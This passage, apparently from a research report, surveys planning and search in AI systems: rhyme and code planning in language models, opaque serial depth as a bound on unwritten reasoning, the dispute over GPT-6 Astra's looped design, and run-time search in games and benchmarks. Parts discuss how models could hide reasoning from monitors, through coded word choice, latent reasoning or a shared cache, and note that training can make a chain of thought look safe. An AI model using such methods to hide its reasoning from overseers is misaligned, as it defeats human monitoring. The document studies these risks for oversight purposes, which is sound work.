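However, the network's choice of route depends partly on which one connects first. The trainers' reward deducted 0.1 for every step, so shorter routes were better, but the values in the path channels don't measure length. The network usually picks the shorter route because paths grow at a limited speed, so a short one connects sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the network take the longer of two routes. The network therefore represents the targets explicitly but not the preference for short routes, a small and harmless case of a learned objective differing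 from the one used in training.

Both sides of the 2022 debate can cite this result as support. The network has the memory that Hubinger and colleagues thought would help, and Sokoban resembles the randomly generated mazes that the sceptical post treated as an exception. The network probably falls short of Wentworth's broader standard, since it only finds routes for boxes. The main findings held in four other networks that the team trained separately, but all had the same design and played the same game.

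### Rhymes and code in language models

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024, writes rhyming couplets. They expected it to improvise the second line until the last word and then look for a rhyme. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit".

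To see how, they built a more readable stand-in for the model out of 30 million "features", units that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. They used the stand-in to form hypotheses, which they tested on the model itself. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit" there, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. Intervening in the same way at any other token didn't change the ending. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases.

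This is a stored plan, and the words leading up to the rhyme depend on it. Having two candidates also comes close to a comparison, but the experiment doesn't show the model working out a line for each word and judging which is better. One word may just have had stronger associations. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and they say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

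In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a test with two conditions. A feature must promote a word that the model will write later, and suppressing the feature early must change the next word, change something in between and remove the later word. They applied the test to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights. Given the carrot line, it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met both conditions. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so the model improvised its rhyme, whereas Haiku had planned ahead.

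The same small model did sometimes plan when writing code. Nainani and colleagues studied 60 short programming tasks that a version of the model trained to follow instructions solves correctly, and found planning in 13, improvisation in 11 and no clear answer in the rest. In one task, the program had to sort pairs by their second element, which Python numbers 1. A feature for "1" was already active when the model wrote an earlier comma. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, which broke the program.

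The version without the extra training solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one failure, it had features for two incompatible formulas, and suppressing the features for the wrong formula produced the right answer. Two plans were competing, as in Sokoban, but the test doesn't show what decided between them. Nainani and colleagues also excluded cases in which suppression made the output nonsensical, because it might have removed a plan or only damaged the model.

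In a follow-up paper, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested how planning changes with size in Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights. They used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Only the largest chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, and the smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the "accountant" features made models that had succeeded do worse on "an". Amplifying those features fivefold helped models that had failed, but amplifying random features did not. On rhyming couplets, however, even the larger models often identified a rhyme early without shaping the line to lead up to it.

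Hanna and Ameisen insist on interventions because a probe can predict a model's later output even when the model isn't planning. For example, a probe could predict the later output of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, although counting needs no plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui used probes to read information about the coming rhyme at the line break in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, and could read it more clearly in larger models. When they intervened on that information, they found that only Gemma-3-27B depended on it.

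These language-model experiments found look-ahead over a few words and some stored plans, but no clear case of a model developing several continuations in its activations and scoring them. They also tested for planning no more than a line or so ahead, in models much weaker than the best current ones. Planning in the Qwen-3 family increased with model size, so its absence from a small model is poor evidence that a large one lacks it.

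## How much reasoning a model can do without writing it down

The design of language models also limits how far ahead they could plan internally. Nearly all of them are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers and so can perform only a limited number of sequential steps in one forward pass. They have to write out any longer chain of reasoning as text.

### Why long reasoning passes through text

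Suppose the warehouse's engineer asks an AI what the stock count for one item will be after 500 updates, where the effect of each update depends on the count so far. The AI can't apply an update until it knows the result of the one before.

Each layer of a transformer works on the results of the layer below, both for the current token and, through a mechanism called attention, for earlier tokens. Results can therefore move up through the layers and across to later tokens, but never back down. When the calculation reaches the top layer, the only new information that returns to the bottom is the token the model has just chosen. Suppose a task requires updating a count 500 times, and each update takes one layer. A model with 60 layers can make at most 60 updates before it must write something, however long the prompt is. It can complete all 500 by periodically writing down the count.

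### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this argument into a number. Counting layers is too crude, because it isn't obvious what counts as a layer and some layers involve more steps than others. They instead treat the network as a circuit of very simple gates. A gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding them or taking the larger, or applies a function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output, and the depth of a network is that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function:

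depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f of (max over paths P in C of length(P))

The circuit's size must grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of weights. Without that limit, a huge lookup table could replace the network and make a long calculation look shallow.

Depth counts only the steps that must happen one after another. A person might add up 500 deliveries one at a time, but a circuit can add them in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in 9 levels. The stock updates have no such shortcut if each rule depends on the count.

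To apply this to a language model, one marks the points where people can read its intermediate results, which are normally the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of computation between one readable point and the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the counting with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output:

1. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight (1 gate) and sets negative results to zero (1 gate), which makes 2.
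2. The second hidden layer multiplies each of its four inputs by a weight (1), adds the four products in pairs (2) and sets negative results to zero (1), which makes 4.
3. The output multiplies four inputs by weights (1) and adds the products (2), which makes 3.

The network's total depth is 9. With eight units in each hidden layer, it would do 80 multiplications instead of 24, but its depth would rise only to 11.

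Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of a circuit they know would work, which gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bound is 4,490 for the version with one billion weights and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion, both at the longest text the model accepts. Text length accounts for only 340 of the larger figure. These bounds count gates in sequence, not reasoning steps. Adding up 4,096 products takes 12 gates in sequence, and a model does such sums several times in each layer.

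The measure is also a poor guide to how many candidates a network can compare at once. Suppose a network scored 1,024 versions of the warehouse program in parallel and picked the best by a knockout tournament. The tournament would take 10 rounds, so the search would be only 10 gates deeper than scoring a single version. Searching a million versions would add 20 gates. The more serious constraint is that the network would need enough room in its activations to hold all the candidates at once. Depth matters more when each attempt builds on the results of the last. Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve some problems that ordinary computers solve in reasonable time, including a standard form of planning. A low opaque serial depth is therefore evidence against long hidden plans, but much weaker evidence against a wide, shallow search.

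### Designs that hide more of the reasoning

Other designs allow much longer hidden chains. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the number of activations that represent each token, and T the number of tokens. The last column gives each formula's value when L = 60, D = 4,096 and T = 131,072. These values leave out constant factors, so they can be compared only with each other.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Example |
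|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a readable chain of thought | L(log T + log D) | 1,740 |
| Recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from each token to the next | (L + T) log D | 1.6 million |
| Transformer with an unreadable chain of thought of 10,000 steps | L × 10,000 × (log T + log D) | 17.4 million |

Doubling the length of the text adds 60 to the first figure but doubles the second. The third design is latent reasoning. In Coconut, a method from Meta, the model feeds its final activations straight back in as the next input instead of choosing a token after each step of its reasoning, so there is nothing readable between the steps. A model that saved activations in a permanent memory, and later read and rewrote them, would have no limit that one could state in terms of L, T and D.

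These figures depend on what counts as readable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave largely to judgement. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a stricter rule. They did the work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A point in the computation counts as a readable bottleneck if it meets three conditions:

- Training on human-understandable material, such as text, code or images, first taught the model what to produce there.
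- The model can't produce anything there beyond the tokens whose meanings it learned in that training.
- Nobody has altered the model so that it treats those tokens as some other kind of data, such as a code for its activations.

Coconut fails the second condition, and so does a model that reasons in extra tokens invented for the purpose, even though it still emits them one at a time. An ordinary chain of thought passes even if later training has turned it into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a developer to be able to calculate the depth before training starts, when nobody can know how legible the text will be. As a result, a low depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the reasoning.

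They also allow more powerful gates, which changes the totals. By their method, the 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B have a depth of 1,922, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 4,490 for the whole model. A depth figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was counted, and Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's.

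Depth has grown slowly in models whose weights are public, and none of these models that writes out its reasoning has a depth above 17,000. Developers have increased serial computation mainly by having models write more. Two recent Chinese models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, have unusually high depth for their number of layers. Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat concerning in Kimi-K3, which uses a partly recurrent mechanism. They attribute DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high depth to a flaw in their definition, which counts some long sequences of steps that do only trivial computation.

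### The dispute over Astra

The question became public in September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026) described reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …* that part of Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. He wrote that part of the model's chain of thought would therefore not appear in words. Raschka disagrees in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, arguing that repeating layers adds hidden computation before each token, as extra layers would, and doesn't in itself suppress written reasoning. A model that does more in each pass may simply need to write less. Raschka is right about the mechanism, since running 32 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 64 layers once.

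OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", its 2023 model. If so, Astra is far shallower than a latent reasoner. But Sheffield and colleagues think the models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. They think even a doubling would be equivalent to years of growth in ordinary transformers.

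Pachocki's statement also doesn't make clear whether he meant the depth for one token or for a whole answer. In a standard transformer the two are almost the same. MBaert (2026), in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth argument*, explains how they could differ in a looped transformer. Models keep a cache of intermediate results from earlier tokens for attention to read. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token but has room in the cache for only five, so that the sixth loop overwrites the results of the first. The first loop of the next token then reads what the previous token's sixth loop produced, so a chain of hidden computation can grow with the length of the text, even if the visible words are filler. A published research model has used such a cache. No public evidence shows that Astra uses one, and one commenter thought that OpenAI's statements would be close to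 lies if it did.

Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried more about the precedent Astra sets than about Astra itself. Developers can train a looped model with few loops and then run it with more, which they can't do with ordinary layers. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent …* (2026), one small research model could make use of 64 loops, but it is unclear whether many loops are worthwhile in big models.

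### How many hidden steps models manage

An upper bound shows the most that a design permits, but a model may use very little of it. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how many planning steps language models can do in a single forward pass. Its puzzle is a network with a central hub and several spokes, each a chain of the same number of nodes. The model receives the list of connections and the name of the node at the end of one spoke, and must name the node on that spoke next to the hub. The spokes look alike from the hub, so the model has to trace the connections through the whole spoke.

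The researchers trained each model except GPT-5.4, which they could not train, on spokes of a single length and told it only whether its final answer was right. A small transformer with 1.6 million weights learned to handle three steps, while GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. GPT-5.4 reached seven after seeing solved examples, with its written reasoning switched off. These figures are generous, because a model passed if it clearly beat guessing for any one of five numbers of spokes. Larger models coped better with many spokes but could handle few additional steps. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, solved wheels with ten spokes that the small transformer could not, but it also reached only three steps.

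No model trained directly on puzzles with six, seven or eight steps did better than chance. Models first trained on shorter spokes could then solve some puzzles with up to eight steps, so they were capable of the longer calculation but couldn't learn it from the longer puzzles alone. In earlier work that Xu and colleagues cite, small transformers learned at least 15 steps when their training mixed easy cases with hard ones. This fits the argument that gradient descent has trouble building a procedure that improves results only when complete. When Xu and colleagues taught models to write out the tracing, the models solved 20-step puzzles after only 20 training updates.

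The ceiling of seven therefore depends partly on training, and a different training method could raise it without adding layers. Xu and colleagues thought the ceiling was unlikely to vanish abruptly in the strongest models, but tests of Astra suggest that it may be rising. MBaert gave OpenAI models long chains of random arithmetic on a few variables and allowed them no written reasoning. At a 50% success rate, Astra managed chains about four times as long as the next-best model's. Some of this lead came from statistical tricks that predict the result without doing every step. On new versions of the test designed to defeat those tricks, Astra's chains were still about three times as long. MBaert concludes that the depth OpenAI quotes is a poor guide to unwritten reasoning. Either a shared cache or better training within the same depth could explain the result, and the test doesn't show which.

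*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) estimates how long a task, measured by the time a person needs, Astra can complete half the time without writing anything down. The answer it gives is between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate is shaky because it depends on an assumption. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the tests, so the team added ten imaginary tests with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. Without that assumption, the central estimate was 2.5 hours, with almost no upper limit. A commenter saw no good reason for the assumption and would conclude only that the figure, if there is one, is above about 8 minutes. Results also varied greatly by task, from about 15 seconds for a type of number puzzle to more than two hours for monitoring another agent's actions.

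The time a person needs to solve a problem is also a poor measure of how many hidden steps a model takes, since the model may recall things a person has to work out, or do several steps in parallel. For example, in one of the team's side experiments, adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each prompt raised Astra's score on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%. The numbers contain no reasoning, but in an ordinary transformer they would let the model do more calculations in parallel, with hardly any more steps in sequence.

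### When longer hidden reasoning stops helping

Models built for latent reasoning don't always benefit from more of it. In *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) followed the hidden steps of small models built on GPT-2 and Llama-1B. In one model that solves graph problems, early steps added new candidates, moving outwards through the graph until possible answers appeared. Later steps mostly changed how strongly the model favoured each existing candidate, and sometimes overturned a correct answer. This resembles the comparison of alternatives that researchers found in the Sokoban network. Forcing the model to turn one early step into a single written token markedly delayed its progress towards the answer, presumably because one token can't represent several candidates.

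In the paper's most striking comparison, models do much better when they are stopped at the first step that gives the right answer, but this requires knowing the answer and gives credit for lucky guesses at any step. The differences were smaller with fixed numbers of steps. Going from four hidden steps to six raised accuracy in 11 of 18 combinations of model and arithmetic test, left it unchanged in 3 and lowered it in 4, never by more than 1.3 points. Using a separate predictor to choose when to stop, without access to the right answer, raised accuracy over the full number of steps in 17 of the 18 combinations, by up to 7.2 points. Extra hidden steps therefore usually helped or did little harm on average, even though they turned some right answers into wrong ones. The models are tiny by current standards, so these results are weak evidence about what latent reasoning could do in a large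 model.

### Whether the text records the reasoning

Even if long reasoning has to pass through tokens, the words need not describe it accurately. Under the depth argument, the tokens only have to carry the information the next steps need. In principle, a transformer could hide that information in its choice of words, in a code no reader would detect. Ordinary training can also make the text less informative without anyone intending it. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) found in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that training a model only to give safe-looking answers can make its reasoning look safe as well.

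Paraphrasing a model's written reasoning is a partial test of whether the reasoning depends on a code in the exact wording, because a paraphrase should destroy such a code. Sheffield and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic trained a base model either on Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning or on paraphrases of it, and got similar performance from both. The useful content of that reasoning was apparently mostly in its meaning. But if the model used a code only rarely, losing it would barely change average performance.

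## How much of a system's performance comes from search at run time

Researchers can measure what search contributes by keeping a system's weights fixed, varying how much it searches, and comparing the results. This is easy with a chess engine, because they can run the same network with and without its tree search. The experiment shows how much search adds to those particular weights. It is harder to work out search's share of the system's total performance, because search and training each make the other more useful.

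### Why the share depends on the order of counting

Suppose a developer tests two models on the same tasks, each with and without search. These figures are invented, and give the percentage of tasks solved:

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20 | 50 |
| Strong model | 60 | 95 |

The strong model with search scores 75 points higher than the weak model without it. If we add search first, it contributes 30 points and the better weights contribute 45. If we improve the weights first, they contribute 40 points and search contributes 35. Search therefore accounts for 40% or 47% of the gain, depending on the order. The order matters because five of the points appear only when the better weights and search are combined. Averaging the two orders gives 43%, but that is an accounting convention that no experiment could confirm.

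The comparison also depends on the scale. Search helps the two models about equally in percentage points, but it multiplies the weak model's odds of success by 4 (from 1:4 to 1:1) and the strong model's by nearly 13 (from 3:2 to 19:1).

A system tested "without search" lacks only the search that the experimenter can switch off. The network may still compare alternatives inside a forward pass, and its weights may be the product of earlier searches. Both complications arise even in board games, where the experiments are cleanest.

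### Board games with the search switched off

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind described in 2017, learned by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses both. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows the move with the highest value of

Q + U, where U is proportional to P/(1 + N)

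Q is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore tries promising moves it has not yet tested and stops trying moves that keep leading to bad positions. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once and the program updates the averages along the path. At the end, the program favours the moves it has tried most.

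In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated their program at 5,185 on the Elo scale when it searched for five seconds per move. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about 75% of games. Without search, the program's neural network played the move it rated most probable and scored 3,055. By the usual Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000, although the formula is unreliable for gaps that large. The zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary, so the gap can't be converted into a percentage of performance that came from search. The network alone scored nearly as high as the 2015 program that beat the European champion, which scored 3,144 with search.

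How much training would it take to replace a given amount of search? Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, answered this for Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method, the successor to AlphaGo Zero's, and on the 9-by-9 board he varied the search at run time between 1 and 512 positions. For each tenfold increase in training compute, a player could do about 15 times less computing at run time and still play equally well:

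run-time compute ∝ (training compute)^−1.18

For networks of equal size, a player that searched 512 positions could play equally well by searching about 34 if it had ten times as much training, or about 2 if it had a hundred times as much. At around 200 times as much training, it would need only a single evaluation, leaving no search for further training to replace.

Jones had expected a given improvement to need much less extra compute at run time than in training. He explains the near-even exchange rate by saying that a search has to find a good move only for the position on the board, while training has to improve play across all positions. The rate compares multiples of different amounts, though. Ten times a training run is far more computing than 15 times the work on one move, so which option uses less computing overall depends on how many games the system will play. Hex on small boards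 is also an easy test, since Jones's best networks reached perfect play.

The third experiment tested play without search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human chess games and used Stockfish 16, a leading engine, to evaluate every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds each. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days. They then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict the evaluations. It reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs.

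Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, each with and without search. A policy network outputs a move directly, and a value network estimates who is winning.

| System | Policy network only | Value network only | With a search of 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Search adds 693 points to AlphaZero when the baseline is its policy network alone, and 478 when it is its value network alone. The value network does better partly because using it to choose a move already involves some search: the program has to evaluate the position after each legal move, about 30 in all, and pick the best. The 270-million-weight network isn't quite "searchless" either, since it works in much the same way, scoring every legal move once, though it doesn't explicitly look any further ahead.

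The systems also differ in ways other than search. The 270-million-weight network learned from Stockfish's evaluations, while AlphaZero and Leela learned from their own games. Most of the programs also had access to the history of the game, while this network received only the current position. Ruoss and colleagues therefore warn against drawing firm conclusions from comparisons between different families of engine. The safest comparisons are of a single system with its search on and off, and these show large gains from search for both engines.

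### Four ways to search with a language model

A language model has no single switch for search, because it can spend run-time compute in several ways.

The most common form of search at run time is longer written reasoning. Performance tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, so each equal gain requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that brute-force guessing can produce a similar line, so such a chart can't show whether o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was thinking well or just trying more things. Its author guessed that o1 did better than brute force, based mainly on how long the model had taken to develop.

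Repeated sampling means making many separate attempts at the same problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts, but one that succeeds on 0.1% has only a 3% chance. Someone also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. For *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The share of problems solved at least once grew more slowly than the logarithm of the number of runs, and seemed to level off below 50%. Across every run of every model that Epoch had tested, 57% of the problems had been solved at least once.

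That ceiling applied only to the models of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier. The problem sets differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but taking more samples from GPT-5 showed no sign of leading to a score near that. The newer model solved problems that repeated sampling had not, because of better weights and whatever longer reasoning they made useful.

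The third method is evolutionary program search, in which each round of candidates builds on the best of the last. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a competition in abstract puzzles, describes such loops as the defining theme of 2025. Some entrants ran the loop on a network's weights instead of on a program, and did well with networks of only 7 million weights and no earlier training. In these systems the training is the search at run time, so we can't measure the search's contribution by holding the weights fixed.

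In the fourth method, an agent hands parts of a task to other agents, which work in parallel and report back. Unlike separate samples, these agents can use one another's results. There is little controlled evidence on how much this improves performance. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems, Adamczewski and Bloom used an agent design that allows delegation and also provides lasting memory and a to-do list. In an earlier test on a different set of unsolved conjectures, this design was no more accurate than a basic agent with minimal tools, but they kept it in case future models could use it better.

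### What program search adds in AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's coding agent, is a clearer case because its language models stay fixed while the programs improve. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve keeps a population of candidate programs, and the user normally supplies the evaluator that scores them. The improvement over the first program therefore comes from work at run time, although the number of candidates doesn't account for all of it.

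Other researchers have built similar systems and removed parts to see what each contributes, a method called ablation. *CodeEvolve* (2025) did this on AlphaEvolve's benchmark problems, comparing its full system with a plainer evolutionary loop and with no evolution, where the model received the same starting prompt and program each time. On the problem of packing 32 circles into a square, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result. With 26 circles, the plainer loop needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system. Only versions that showed the model a few other solutions from the population could beat AlphaEvolve. All versions used the same model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, with the same weights, so the differences came from how the search was organised.

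Another ablation tested the value of outside knowledge. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) compared evolution that relied on the model's own knowledge with a version that also researched the literature:

| Task | Starting score | Evolution alone | Evolution with literature research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting properties of molecules | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.815 |
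| Packing circles | 0.389 | 2.735 | 2.981 |

Evolution alone achieved about 91% of the total gain in circle packing but only 25% in the molecule task. The experiment didn't test literature research without evolution, so any gain that needed both is counted as coming from the research. Reading the literature also happens at run time, but it draws on other people's past work.

People contribute to the search too. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics. The experts spent many months revising their experiments, because the constraints and rewards that would lead the system to valid solutions became clear only as results came in. A record result that AlphaEvolve finds in its final run may therefore depend on a long human search for the right way to pose the problem.

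### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same benchmark. The higher score took less computing, so more search does not explain the difference.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and goal, and then plan. A harness is the software that connects a model to such a test. Under the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. Under the Provider Adapter, the software preserved the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories instead of losing them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs at several levels of reasoning effort, including these:

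| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

This is a real version of the invented table. Moving from no reasoning under the Standard harness to maximum reasoning under the adapter gains 63.4 points. Reasoning contributes 27.5 of those points (43%) if we increase it first, but only 1.9 (3%) if we change the harness first. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, since a model that already scores 96.7% has little left to gain. The "none" setting also doesn't remove reasoning entirely, because the model can still write notes and learn from the results of its moves.

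On games that both set-ups solved, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offers a plausible explanation, based on the same kind of change with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long, so the model had to work out each game again at every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra also suggest that search helps more when a system can keep what it has found.

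Models should be compared on the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted that many reports set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. This is still a very large improvement, and it came with new weights as well as whatever else OpenAI changed between the two models.

At maximum effort under the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, so it didn't succeed by trying moves until something worked. Any search it did took place mostly in its reasoning or inside the network. In a different set-up that let it run code, it searched visibly by writing its own programs, including a maze solver that it later extended to handle guards and patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

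### The Erdős problems, with a fixed budget and without one

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test on 68 conjectures that, unlike the puzzle games, nobody had solved by August 2026. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised all of them. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The search can use this check to grade its attempts, and the check is very unlikely to pass a plausible but wrong argument.

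Five models each made one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets. Across all attempts it solved five:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
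| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Total spending rose about elevenfold, from about $20,000 to over $220,000, while the number of solutions rose two and a half times. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search, because Epoch also varied the agent's design and tried some problems more often than others. The table's results for individual problems are more informative. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, always for less than $300, so they didn't need extra search. The other three needed a larger budget, and Astra solved two of them only once in three attempts. Epoch completed between two and five attempts on each of 56 problems that Astra never solved, 172 in all. Most of the problems apparently couldn't be solved with that much additional sampling.

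A $300 limit doesn't buy every model the same amount of computing, which complicates comparisons between them. OpenAI also hadn't published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software metered the model's spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which were about half as high. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that the attempts that ran out of money had really spent $545 to $572. They therefore counted only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices, which excluded a $405 solution to problem 1. But the software had shown Astra the wrong remaining budget while it worked, and Astra might have paced itself differently with the correct figure.

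Even so, the ten successes out of ten on problems 74 and 126 are good evidence that Astra's weights matter, since every other model failed on both with the same budget per attempt. Some of the money also went to translating arguments into Lean rather than finding them. An earlier AI proof of a different Erdős conjecture took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, and its Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. A model could therefore find an argument and run out of budget before finishing the Lean proof.

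### Do recent gains come mostly from run-time compute?

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks recent AI gains come mostly from letting models reason for longer at run time. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), he compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, with the model he assumed it was built on, the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5. He plotted the newer model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, and read off what it would score if it wrote only as many tokens as the older one. He credited any advantage at that length to training, and the rest of the gain to longer reasoning.

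| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest reasoning was about 30 times as long as the older model's and took 30 times as much compute on every use.

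These shares depend on which change is counted first. Ord improves the weights first and then lengthens the reasoning. Counting in the other order would require letting the older model write 30 times as much, and his data include no such test. If the older model gained nothing because it had never learned to use the extra length, training would get credit for all 34 points on MATH. Ord recognises that training made long reasoning productive. His figures are a good estimate of how much the newer model would lose if it had to write as briefly as its predecessor, which is the relevant quantity for anyone paying to run it, but they don't establish that training contributed only the rest of the gain.

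An earlier estimate by Ho and Berg at Epoch AI, which Ord discusses, used the same two models and divided the credit about equally between training and reasoning. They credited training with the improvement from the older model to the newer one with reasoning switched off. But even then, the newer model wrote out about twice as much working as the older one. Ord attributes the benefit of that extra working to run-time compute, so the disagreement is largely about which gains to count as training and which as reasoning.

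Ord (2025) extended the argument in a second essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, which concluded that reinforcement learning delivers little improvement for answers of a fixed length, so future progress will rely more on paying for longer ones. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely through longer outputs. It suggests that Ord may even underrate run-time compute, since his estimates mostly leave out methods such as best-of-n sampling.

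Epoch disputes his comparison of the two kinds of scaling. OpenAI's charts for o1 show that 100 times more run-time compute raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. If 100 times more training compute gives only about half the improvement, matching the run-time improvement takes 100 × 100, or 10,000, times more training compute. But OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, and the trend lines are based on few data points. Other training methods have since shown slopes more than twice as steep as that of a common earlier method, though in much smaller experiments.

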